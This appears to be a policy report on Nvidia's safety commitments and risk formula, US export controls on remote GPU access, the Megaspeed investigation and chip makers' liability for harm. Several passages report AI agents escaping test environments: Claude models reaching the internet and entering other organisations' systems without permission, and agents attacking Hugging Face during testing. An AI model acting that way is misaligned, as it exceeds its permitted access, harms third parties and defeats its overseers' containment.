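The formula can't produce 49. Each bracket adds two numbers chosen from 0.5, 1 and 2, so it can only equal 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4. The highest possible score below 64 is therefore 48 (3 × 4 × 4 or 4 × 3 × 4), which may have been the intended score.

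A score of 5 is possible, but only on an optimistic assumption. The first safeguard blocks harmful prompts, which lowers the frequency. The second limits how many requests a user can send, which slows the onset. The third adds a hidden watermark, which makes the disinformation easier to detect. Duration and predictability stay the same. Starting from 48, one way to reach 5 is:

before: 4 × (1 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 48

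after: 1 × (1 + 1) × (0.5 + 2) = 5

These safeguards can lower the score from 48 to 5 only if the prompt filter cuts the frequency from the highest level to the lowest. If the filter cut it only to "low", the score could not fall below 7.5. Such a large cut would be hard for a filter to achieve. In the outside test of 18 checking models, Nvidia's model did badly when users encoded their harmful requests.

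The definition of severity is a bigger problem than the wrong number. It includes how long a harm lasts and how quickly it begins, but not how many people it affects or how badly. An agent that instantly and permanently deletes one customer's holiday photos gets the maximum severity score, the same as a model that helps someone release a deadly virus. If the virus release were very unlikely, it could score at most 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, while the deleted photos could score 64 if such losses were common and equally hard to foresee and detect.

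Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that a single score gives little insight. They use the formula mainly to compare risks, so that engineers can decide what to fix first. But a comparison that ignores the size of the harm could easily put the wrong risk first. They do discuss larger dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and plan to test frontier models against extreme scenarios. As a last resort, they write, Nvidia could withdraw or delete a model. But when they present the formula, they don't name a score that would lead Nvidia to do so, although the Seoul commitments called for such thresholds.

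### Does Nvidia build frontier models?

Simkin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Nvidia was not developing frontier models. They defined a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence". Taken literally, this definition excludes a model that only equals the best existing one, so at any moment most of the accord's signatories would have no frontier model on the market.

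Under a broader test in the same policy, a model can also reach MR5, the level for frontier models, through a "wide-variety of undefined capabilities". A general-purpose language model could meet that description without being the best at anything.

Nvidia has trained general-purpose language models for years, under the name Nemotron. Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, an interview from January 2026 with one of the Nvidia vice-presidents who lead the work, includes a list of them. Nemotron-4 340B, from June 2024, has 340 billion weights, and Nvidia trained it on about 9 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, that took:

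6 × 3.4 × 10¹¹ × 9 × 10¹² ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is above the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk. Nvidia had therefore trained a model above that threshold more than a year before it said it wasn't developing frontier models.

Nemotron 3 Nano, from December 2025, is much smaller. It has 31.6 billion weights but uses only about 3.2 billion of them for each token, and Nvidia trained it on 25 trillion tokens. That comes to about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth of the EU threshold. Nvidia planned two larger versions, Super and Ultra, for the first half of 2026.

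Nvidia's statement was probably true by its own narrow definition, because other developers' models were more capable. But the company has since signed an accord about frontier models and accepted deadlines for it, so it can't sensibly maintain that the accord applies to none of its models. The auditor Nvidia hires will need to know which Nemotron models to examine.

Nvidia employs more than 500 technical staff on models that it gives away, which Catanzaro called "a business decision". He said that Nvidia learns from training models what its next chips should do well, which customers often won't reveal because the knowledge is expensive to gain. Open models also bring more people into AI, and Nvidia can grow whenever AI does. He added that the model "is not the thing that runs our business, it's the systems".

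This gives Nvidia one advantage as a developer. It doesn't depend on a model's subscription revenue, so it can better afford to delay a release that looks dangerous. But it also profits from wide use of AI, whether or not the models are safe.

### What more computing is worth to Nvidia

The figures given earlier allow a rough estimate of how much Nvidia would lose if AI grew more slowly. A data centre uses about twice the rated power of its chips, so a one-gigawatt site can run about 500,000 B200s at 1,000 watts each. At 72 chips to a rack, they fill nearly 7,000 racks, which cost about $21 billion at $3 million each. Server builders and makers of other parts take a share, but much of the money goes to Nvidia.

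If one customer postponed such a site for a year to test its models for longer, Nvidia would receive its share a year late. Hiring an auditor and holding a board meeting cost almost nothing by comparison, so a promise to audit models is poor evidence that a vendor would support a slowdown.

Nvidia has also invested in its customers. In September 2025 it announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. The plan tied the money to growth, because OpenAI would receive each part only after putting more of Nvidia's systems into service. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. If an AI company in which Nvidia holds shares slows down and its rivals don't, Nvidia could sell fewer chips and its stake could lose value.

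Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* describes Huang as influential with the Trump administration. In July 2025, days after he met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government would let it sell the H20 chip to China again. The timing doesn't prove that the meeting changed the decision, but few companies get to make their case to the president in person. Nvidia also opposes compulsory tracking of its chips.

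At the meeting that produced the accord, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres despite nearby residents' concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Nvidia will probably gain far more from faster construction than the accord will cost it.

### Huang's case for going faster

Huang argues that his business does not conflict with safety. "We need to accelerate the development of AI as fast as possible," he said in an interview with Goldman Sachs, probably from 2023, because "safety requires technology". He compared AI to cars, which have become much safer as the technology advanced. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings and made ChatGPT's answers more accurate and appropriate. He also mentioned systems that let a model look up information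 in a defined set of documents.

Huang is partly right. Researchers can't fully test a safety method for capable models until those models exist, and training on human feedback made chatbots both safer and more useful. But his argument for speeding everything up works only if safety research speeds up more than the rest, and he gave no reason to expect that. If models improve twice as fast and safety research also moves twice as fast, developers still have half as much time to find each model's flaws before the next one arrives.

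The history of cars doesn't clearly support him either. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, but it took federal rules in 1968 to put seat belts in every new car in the US.

Huang accepts some regulation. He expects existing agencies to regulate AI in their own fields, so the road-safety agency would judge AI in cars and the aviation agency would judge AI in planes. He rejects a "universal, galactic, planetary" system for all AI because he thinks nobody could know enough to run it. Specialist agencies do know more about cars and planes than a new AI agency would. But Huang assumes that AI will "come into the world as a product or service", and some of the harm in 2026 happened before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so no car or aviation regulator would have examined them.

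By July 2026 he was openly criticising warnings about AI. He told Axios it was "complete nonsense" that AI would end humanity or destroy half of American jobs. He saw a greater danger in frightening workers and companies away from AI. He urged policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives and not to restrict the technology because of scenarios that hadn't materialised. He also suggested that some companies wanted regulations "to their advantage". Axios notes that he didn't name OpenAI or Anthropic, which have both pressed Washington to take the risks seriously and are major customers of Nvidia.

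Huang may well be right about some companies' motives. A large developer can afford compliance staff that a start-up can't, so strict rules could protect its position. But he has at least as strong an interest in light rules, and neither side's motives show how large the risk is. Calling a prediction of extinction nonsense also doesn't answer the more common warning that extinction is possible and that even a small chance of it justifies precautions.

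Events since July have weakened his point about scenarios that haven't materialised. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. These cases are far less serious than human extinction, but they are early, small examples of what the developers had warned about.

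At the White House in September, Duball reports, Huang still said that "there's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, took almost the opposite view. He argued that the risks will fall only with legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that push developers into unsafe decisions to the public's detriment. Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies in that race, so it earns more when they are all afraid of falling behind, whichever of them wins.

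Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, had made a similar argument in May 2026, when the White House was reportedly considering a working group to oversee tests of powerful models before release. He welcomed this as a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin, *White House working group on AI*, 2026). Four months later, Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

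### Why a vendor might still want safety

Nvidia also has commercial reasons to want AI to be safe. The accord's signatories wrote that companies should develop AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", and a vendor depends on that trust too, even when an accident is not its fault.

Trust also affects where data centres can be built. People who fear AI are more likely to oppose a new site near their homes, and if the site isn't built, vendors can't sell racks for it.

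The AI companies that Nvidia sells to and invests in are also exposed to lawsuits. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and that Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its share prospectus. Large damages would leave these companies with less to spend on chips and reduce the value of Nvidia's stakes in them.

These incentives favour some safety measures over others. Guardrails need extra computation, and confidential computing gives customers a reason to buy newer chips, so Nvidia can profit from both. Delaying a training run or turning away a questionable buyer costs it money. The need to keep customers' trust also gives Nvidia more reason to prevent a public disaster than to prevent harm that customers never notice, such as a criminal using stolen weights for years.

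Fear of regulation can push a vendor further than trust does, but only when a law seems likely. Fleet Intelligence may be an example. It was optional for nearly a year. Then, when the Chip Security Act was close to passing, Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use it. The company gave other reasons, and the timing may be a coincidence. If it isn't, Nvidia's voluntary measures depend partly on the threat of legal requirements, which the company opposes.

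## What must vendors and cloud operators know about their customers?

Nvidia can change its voluntary promises at will, but it must obey export law. A company that ships a data-centre chip out of the United States may need a government licence, depending on the chip, destination, buyer and use. Since 19 November 2026, it also matters who rents the chip after the sale.

### Licences and "knowledge"

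BIS, the export-control bureau, rates chips by *total processing performance* (TPP). This is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The chip does half as many operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, but the bit length is doubled, so its total processing performance (TPP) is the same. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more generally needs a licence for export to China.

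If a licence requirement depends on the destination, it applies whatever the seller knows about the buyer, but if it depends on the use, it applies only if the seller has "knowledge" of that use. US export regulations define knowledge broadly to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer knowledge if a company ignores facts it has or deliberately avoids learning them. A seller therefore can't protect itself by not asking questions, though one that asks sensible questions and is told convincing lies may well have no knowledge in this sense.

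BIS guidance from May 2025 lists warning signs for sellers, such as a data centre that can't confirm it has enough power and cooling for the servers it ordered. The Bangkok firm in the Supermicro case would have been an obvious customer to ask for this confirmation, because its power needs were implausible.

Sellers must find out the most about their customers when they want to ship to China itself. Under a rule published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026), BIS decides case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, a category that includes the H200 but not the B200. BIS normally refused these applications before the rule. The seller must describe how the buyer checks its own customers and guards the building. It must also list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and have an independent American laboratory test each shipment.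 If the buyer rents out the chips, the seller must verify that the buyer won't pass on weights trained on them to anyone not named in the licence without BIS's agreement.

The January rule still applies a presumption of refusal when a Chinese company wants the chips for a site outside China. A Hangzhou company would therefore have had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s at a site in China than at one in Kuala Lumpur.

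### Why renting was different

Until November, the same company could avoid the problem by renting computing power. BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS thought of an export as something that crosses a border, such as a machine or a copy of a program, and a customer in Shanghai who used a server in Malaysia received only the results.

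That distinction made more sense in 2009 than it does now. When a developer trains a language model, the results are the weights, which the developer can download without physically handling a chip.

The new rule controls the movement of the chip and treats its later rental as a forbidden use unless BIS has granted a licence. It doesn't declare the rental itself to be an export. Wiley Rein concludes that the old exception survives in a much narrower form. Nvidia says it supports legislation that would give the rule explicit statutory authority, which suggests that the rule's current legal basis could be firmer.

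### The rule of November 2026

The rule is an *interim final rule*, meaning it is already in force while BIS takes comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main provision, section 744.24. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

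| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to pass the threshold | Rated power of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 5,000 | About 2,400 | 960 kilowatts |
| H100 or H200 | About 15,800 | About 760 | 530 kilowatts |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 330 | 330 kilowatts |

Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 700 H100s to the company in Hangzhou. That is about 11.1 million TPP, so section 744.24 doesn't apply. The company then asks for 100 more, which would bring the total to about 12.7 million. A supplier that knows about the plan needs a licence to ship the extra chips. If the operator instead reassigns 100 H100s that it has been renting to a Korean customer, the change of use counts as a transfer, and the operator itself needs the licence, even if it bought the chips third-hand.

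The operator can't avoid the threshold by putting 400 of the chips in each of two *linked data centres*, which share work and copy data as a single system. It is less clear whether BIS counts several customers together or separately. Morrison Foerster refers to computing power provided to "companies", while Wiley Rein refers to "an entity". If BIS counts each customer separately, ten unrelated Chinese companies could each rent 700 H100s at the same site.

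The threshold also applies to computing capacity, regardless of how long the customer rents it. A customer who rents 800 H100s for a week exceeds it, but one who rents 700 for a year does not, despite getting about 46 times as much computing. At 40 per cent of their peak eight-bit rate, 700 H100s would do nearly 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations in that year, well over the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk.

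Operators that already provided this much computing to Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", a threat mainly to their next order of chips. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legality of such earlier arrangements contestable.

A second provision requires a licence for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees an unusually high risk of diversion. It exempts buyers with American headquarters or an American parent, as long as the supplier reports the shipments. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the reports are monthly, and that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence rules. This provision is easier to enforce than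 section 744.24 because prosecutors don't have to prove what the seller knew about the buyer's tenants.

| | Chip seller | Data-centre operator |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | Find out where the chips are going and who owns the buyer; get a licence if one is needed | Describe its plans and customers truthfully |
| When customers rent the chips | No licence needed for a rental it had no reason to expect when it sold the chips | Trace each customer's ultimate parent; add up the TPP across linked sites |
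| When the use changes | Take the new use into account before shipping more | Get a licence before the total for Chinese companies passes the threshold |
| Existing services | Check the status of a data centre before supplying it again | Get a licence by 17 February 2027 |

The operator has more continuing work because it knows its tenants. Nvidia may never hear their names.

Section 744.24 doesn't seem to cover data centres in the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and shipping a chip from a warehouse in California to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. BIS also says the rule is aimed at data centres in third countries.

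### Earlier plans for checking customers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule for American data centres. It would have required US cloud operators and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and keep records such as names, addresses, sources of payment and IP addresses. They would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was still unfinished in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI reporting requirements.

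In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill whose customer rules didn't depend on nationality. They would have applied to operators of clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. An operator would have had to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, assess whether the customer intended to do so, keep the records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's models promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly to the bill as a whole, which he said judged models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their use was.

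Reaching 10²⁰ operations a second takes about 50,000 H100s at their eight-bit rate, more than 60 times the new export threshold. The thresholds differ because California was looking for the few developers who could train the most powerful models, while the export rule is meant to limit how much American computing power a rival country can use.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist and colleagues, makes the fullest case for using cloud operators. It proposes that operators secure the models on their machines, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers are doing, and act against those who break the rules. The new export rule depends on record-keeping and verification, though only for some customers, and leaves operators to decide how to do both.

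### What an operator can learn without reading the data

Heim, Fist and colleagues argued that operators mostly have the records they need to measure a customer's computing and to tell training from inference.

A cloud operator can apply the TPP threshold using only billing records, without knowing anything about the program a customer is running. At eight H100s per server, a customer crosses the threshold with the 95th server.

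Power and network records are harder to use. A training run's chips draw power and exchange data in a regular rhythm, while a chatbot's chips are busier when its users are awake and exchange more of their data with computers outside the data center. The operator needs separate meters for each row or rack to see the difference, because the 330 B200s that reach the threshold draw a third of a megawatt, which would barely show in the total for a 100-megawatt site. Newer chips will make this harder, because each generation needs less power to reach the threshold.

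None of these records shows who ultimately owns the customer, which is what matters most under the new rule. To find out, the operator needs company registers, bank details and the names of shareholders. A Singaporean subsidiary that openly belongs to a Chinese group is easy to identify, but it is not easy to identify a shell company with a hired director, and its electricity bill does not distinguish it from other customers.

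The recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people are also exempt. An operator relying on this exemption has to know what the chips are doing, and it can't tell from billing records whether a busy chip is ranking products or training a language model. The operator may have to take the customer's word or inspect the software.

### The case of Megaspeed

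The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed shows how much a seller's checks can miss. Nobody has proved that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) lists no public charges or court filings as of 1 December.

A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gives the official account. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore had opened its own inquiry in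 February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026).

A company on a no-sell list can still get chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on Malaysian trade records, which show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after the ban. Even if each chip is counted at the B200's lower rating, the total is more than 50 times the new threshold. Nvidia says the ban is still in place and that Commerce has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements. Parts and replacements would hardly explain a $787 million delivery, but server builders and resellers also sell Nvidia's chips.

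Indirect sales also undermined Nvidia's inspections. Bloomberg found that Nvidia had told US officials that Megaspeed bought 50,000 fewer chips through hardware partners than it actually did. This may explain why Nvidia at first found about 50,000 fewer chips than Megaspeed had reportedly imported. Inspectors working from a list that is 50,000 chips short can find every chip on it and still overlook missing ones. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be.

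Checking Megaspeed's name against official lists wouldn't have helped either. The company was not on Commerce's trade blacklist on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). Such checks will stay weak for companies that share an owner with a blacklisted company. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a rule in 2025 to extend its restrictions to listed companies' affiliates, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) puts the rule off until at least 10 January 2027.

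A visit to Megaspeed's offices might have revealed more. CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* (2026) describes suspicions that the company is a front for the Chinese government. Empty offices are a good reason to ask a customer of this size who runs it and who pays for the chips, though they don't prove the suspicions, since a cloud company's machines are elsewhere.

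Nvidia says the claims of diversion were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year", as quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Megaspeed cites several inspections over six months by BIS, the Malaysian government and Nvidia, and says they found no evidence of violations. "Debunked" is too strong while a criminal investigation is open, but the inspections count in Megaspeed's favour, and the trade records show chips arriving in Malaysia, not in China.

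Under the November rule, a supplier would need a licence to send those GB300s to Megaspeed in Malaysia. BIS would decide on the sale before the chips left, instead of asking Nvidia for its records afterwards. But the government would have to do its own checks well, and its agents had already visited Megaspeed months before the GB300s arrived.

### Nvidia's new compliance posts

The Megaspeed case became a crisis for Nvidia in November 2026, when Jensen Huang admitted an affair with Alice Huang, who Megaspeed says left the company in August 2025. US officials reportedly believe she is a Chinese intelligence asset, which China denies. Jensen Huang resigned, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Nvidia said input from senior US officials had made the board confident that his return posed no national security risk. A committee of independent directors is still investigating.

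The board also set up a permanent committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance and national security risks. On 30 November Nvidia announced three changes among its senior staff:

- A new chief compliance officer, whom it has yet to hire, will oversee export controls and other compliance.
- The chief security officer will report directly to Huang.
- A new vice-president for global intelligence will lead a team of people with government experience and deal with the intelligence agencies.

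The compliance officer may have to refuse a customer whom the chief executive, Jensen Huang, knows well, so it matters whom the officer reports to. Under the first announcement, the officer would report to a committee of the board. A week later, Nvidia said the officer would report to Huang and the board. That arrangement is weaker unless the officer can go to the directors without Huang's approval.

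Nvidia also promised to apply the remote access rule worldwide, which adds little because the rule already applies everywhere. A more useful promise would be to require every server builder and reseller to report the final buyer of each machine, because the missing 50,000 chips were in that part of the supply chain.

### Cost, privacy and lost business

The paperwork alone is probably affordable. In the January rule, BIS estimated that a licence application takes 29.7 minutes. That may be enough time to fill in the form, but not to collect a buyer's security plans, its list of remote users and a laboratory's test results. But even a few weeks of a lawyer's time would cost little compared with 760 H100s, which cost about $19 million at $25,000 each.

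Delay and duplication could cost much more. Chips held up for three months by a licence application earn nothing in that time. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the machines that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest. Operators that do this can't shift work freely to wherever there is spare capacity.

The privacy objection is strongest against the identity checks. An operator would have to keep passports, bank details or ownership records for customers who have done nothing wrong, and a thief or a government could misuse them. The threshold intrudes much less. Even with confidential computing, an operator knows from the bill how many chips a customer used and for how long, so it can enforce a TPP limit on work it can't read. The exemption for recommendation systems is a problem for privacy because it gives operators a reason to inspect what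 customers run.

The rule will certainly cost some operators customers, and China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The rule may also push Chinese companies towards Huawei, but Huawei ships too little computing power to replace much rented capacity soon. Local operators in Malaysia and Singapore have a stronger complaint, because they must wait for a licence to buy chips while American competitors in the same countries only need their suppliers to file reports.

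Chinese companies can also rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, which is cheaper than changing suppliers. Training one model across several operators would be slow, though less so with methods that rarely exchange data between sites. Serving a finished model that way would be easy, because the copies don't need to communicate.

### National security and model safety

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule's purpose is to protect US national security. Whether a customer needs a licence depends on who the customer is, regardless of how dangerous its model is. For example, a careful Chinese laboratory needs a licence to study drug side effects on 800 H100s in Malaysia, while a reckless American start-up can rent 50,000 in Texas without one.

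The two aims overlap in places. A limit on rented chips would slow down a foreign military trying to train a model for cyberattacks, or a state trying to serve a stolen American model to thousands of its own hackers. Records of who rented what would also help investigators after an attack. But a criminal who runs a stolen model on one H200 uses about 16,000 TPP, roughly a thousandth of the threshold, and section 744.24 does not require the operator to ask that customer anything.

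The November rule also removed a control that was closer to model safety, the export category that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 for the weights of advanced AI models. This changed nothing in practice, because BIS had announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule containing the category. But the government no longer has that category for models, although it now has a detailed system for licensing the chips that run them.

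## Who answers for harm: the chip maker, the cloud operator or the model developer?

Export law governs whom a vendor may supply. A vendor that obeys it can still sell a part of something that injures people, and other rules determine whether the vendor is responsible for the injury. Courts can make a company pay compensation. Under standards that no court enforces, a company should also use its influence over its customers.

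### Knowledge, power, closeness and gain

Suppose a gang rents eight H200 chips from a cloud operator and runs a language model on them to break into a hospital's network. The gang is guilty, but the hospital may try to hold someone else responsible, especially if nobody can find the gang. Whether a company shares the responsibility depends mainly on four things.

One factor is what each company knows. Nvidia, which designed the chips, doesn't know the gang exists. The cloud operator knows the gang's account name and hours of use but not its purpose. If the hospital traces the attack to the operator's servers and complains, and the operator keeps serving the gang, it does so knowingly.

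The company's power to prevent the harm matters too. The cloud operator can disconnect the servers in minutes, but Nvidia can't. The model's developer can close the gang's account if it runs the model itself, but it can't stop the gang from running downloaded weights.

A company is closer to a harm when fewer decisions by other people come between its act and the harm. After Nvidia sold the chips, a server builder chose a buyer, the operator accepted a customer and the gang picked a target. Each decision made the harm harder for Nvidia to foresee.

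The last consideration is who profited. The operator earned rent from the attack, while Nvidia earned no more than it would have if a university had rented the servers. Profit is weak evidence of fault, since the electricity company profited too. It is a better reason to make a company pay when nobody was careless, because a seller can spread the cost over all its customers. If one chip in a million caused an injury costing $1 million, adding a dollar to the price of each $25,000 chip would cover it.

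These considerations often conflict. Nvidia profits more from AI than almost any other company, but it is usually several steps away from the harm. A company can also limit its knowledge by not asking questions, and its power by selling through resellers. Under many laws, a company's liability therefore depends on what it should have known and could reasonably have done.

### Is a general-purpose supplier answerable for its customers?

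In May 2026 a lawyer for the chip maker Texas Instruments told a federal judge that the company sold "lawful products that somehow — we don't know how — made it into Russian weapons" (Curriden, 2026, *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*). The argument behind the remark has four premises, and an AI chip maker could use all of them.

The argument starts from the fact that a GPU is a lawful product with many good uses, but a particular sale can have a much narrower purpose. A vendor that sells 1,000 GPUs to a weather service does something different from one that sells the same GPUs to a police ministry and helps it adapt them to pick out members of a religious minority.

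Suppliers can also argue that they can't tell which customers will misuse the product. This is plausible for a cheap chip that distributors sell by the million, but less so for a rack that costs $3 million, because such racks have few buyers and a vendor can ask each of them what the machines are for. Ignorance is also a poor excuse when there were warning signs, a principle already found in export law.

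The supplier also argues that it has no control once the goods have left. This is mostly right for a chip maker, though it can still withhold support and refuse the next order. It is wrong for a cloud operator, because the customer needs the operator's service every hour. Lack of control can also be the vendor's own decision. Nvidia, for example, refuses to build kill switches into its chips, saying they would make the chips less secure. If so, the refusal may be responsible, but Nvidia has to defend that decision on its merits and can't use the lack of a switch as an excuse.

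Two people can be responsible for the same injury, which contradicts the last premise, that the customer alone is responsible for harm they freely chose to do. Someone who lends a car to a drunk friend shares the blame if the friend crashes, though the driver is more to blame. American courts call the lender's fault *negligent entrustment*.

In most cases, vendors should not have to answer for what customers do with their products. If they had to answer for every misuse, they would have to monitor all their customers or turn away the ones they didn't know. This defense fails when a vendor knew of the danger, or ignored clear signs of it, and could have acted at a reasonable cost.

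American courts have drawn a similar line in terrorism cases. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack, because they had treated the group's members much like any other users. Skadden's *Litigation Under the Antiterrorism Act* (2026) describes how a federal appeals court then applied this test to medical suppliers accused of giving money and supplies to the Iraqi Ministry of Health, which the plaintiffs say terrorist organisations controlled. The court revived the case, but the plaintiffs still have to prove their claims. A vendor whose chips reach a buyer through the open market is more like Twitter, while one that negotiates a large contract with a particular ministry is more like the medical suppliers.

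### What due diligence means for a chip maker

In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, companies should carry out *due diligence*, which means continually working to find, prevent and answer for harm linked to their business. What a company should do depends on whether it causes the harm, contributes to it or is directly linked to it. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, applied these categories to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The examples in the table are illustrative and do not come from the OECD.

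| Relation to the harm | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causes it | A cloud operator's data centre uses so much water that a town runs short | Stop, and make good the damage |
| Contributes to it substantially | A vendor adapts its chips for a police force known to persecute a minority | Stop its own part, help to make good the damage, and press the police to change |
| Is directly linked to it | A reseller's customer uses the chips for persecution, and the vendor had no warning | Use its influence to prevent more harm |

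A company can move from one category to another. If it learns that a business partner is doing harm, but keeps trading with that partner and does nothing about the harm, it may go from being directly linked to the harm to contributing to it.

In its guidance, the OECD lists semiconductor manufacturers, their distributors and cloud providers among the suppliers of AI "inputs", and expects them to carry out due diligence. It leaves mining and the manufacture of components to separate guidance. Most of the practical examples are for companies that build or run AI systems, so the guidance establishes a chip maker's responsibility more clearly than it explains how to meet it.

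Some of the OECD's advice is specific enough to use. It suggests that companies flag high-risk sales, check them further before approving them, and perhaps combine this with their export-control checks. A supplier that flags an AI developer as high-risk should ask which dangers the developer has found, what it is doing about them and how it would compensate victims. Nvidia could ask a customer ordering 10,000 GPUs these questions much more easily than it could ask someone buying a graphics card.

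The OECD suggests that after a sale, companies use services the AI system needs, such as customer support and updates, as leverage. But a chip maker that withholds a security fix from an abusive government might also expose the data of the people that government is watching. Refusing spare parts or future orders would be safer, though the chips already delivered would keep working.

The OECD mentions semiconductor manufacturers as possible *control points*, meaning the few companies through which much of an industry's trade passes. It advises other companies to focus on checking whether control points do their own due diligence. However, it acknowledges that customers may find it difficult or impossible to stop buying from a major chip maker. A start-up that threatened to leave Nvidia over its human-rights record would have little influence.

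The OECD tells companies to prioritize risks by considering how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, how many people it would affect and whether it could be undone. Nvidia's own risk formula leaves out how many people would be affected.

The OECD's recommendations are voluntary, and the OECD states that they are distinct from legal liability. Victims can complain to a *National Contact Point*, a government office that can offer mediation but can't order a company to pay. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive is due to require some due diligence from the largest companies from 2029, but it focuses on their suppliers and distributors and doesn't cover what customers do with a finished product.

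*New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI*, by the campaign group OECD Watch, welcomes the guidance's practical steps but also criticises it for failing to identify AI's many risks to people and the environment. This lack of detail is a particular problem for hardware vendors, because they have less experience than model developers in considering how AI harms people.

### Does the EU AI Act cover chips?

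Article 25 of the EU AI Act divides duties among the companies behind a *high-risk* AI system, such as one that helps to diagnose patients or selects job applicants. Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. A company that supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" for the system must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

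Lawyers could argue either way about whether a chip is one of these components. The word is broad enough to include chips, and no AI system works without a processor. But the Act's introductory text gives examples such as training and testing a model or integrating it into software, which suggests that its drafters were thinking mainly of software and services. Contracts also matter, because a provider that rents GPUs buys a service from the cloud operator and may have no contract with Nvidia. A company that buys Nvidia processors for a surgical robot is more likely to have one.

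Even if article 25 covers a chip, the chip maker only has to help the provider and doesn't take over responsibility for what the system does. Free, open-source tools are exempt from this duty, so it probably wouldn't apply to Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails. The Act's main list of fines covers providers, importers, distributors and deployers, but not component suppliers.

The article is stricter with companies that change a system's purpose. If a hospital turns a general chatbot into a diagnostic tool, the hospital can become the provider and take on the provider's duties. The Act originally applied most of these duties from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in many cases until December 2027.

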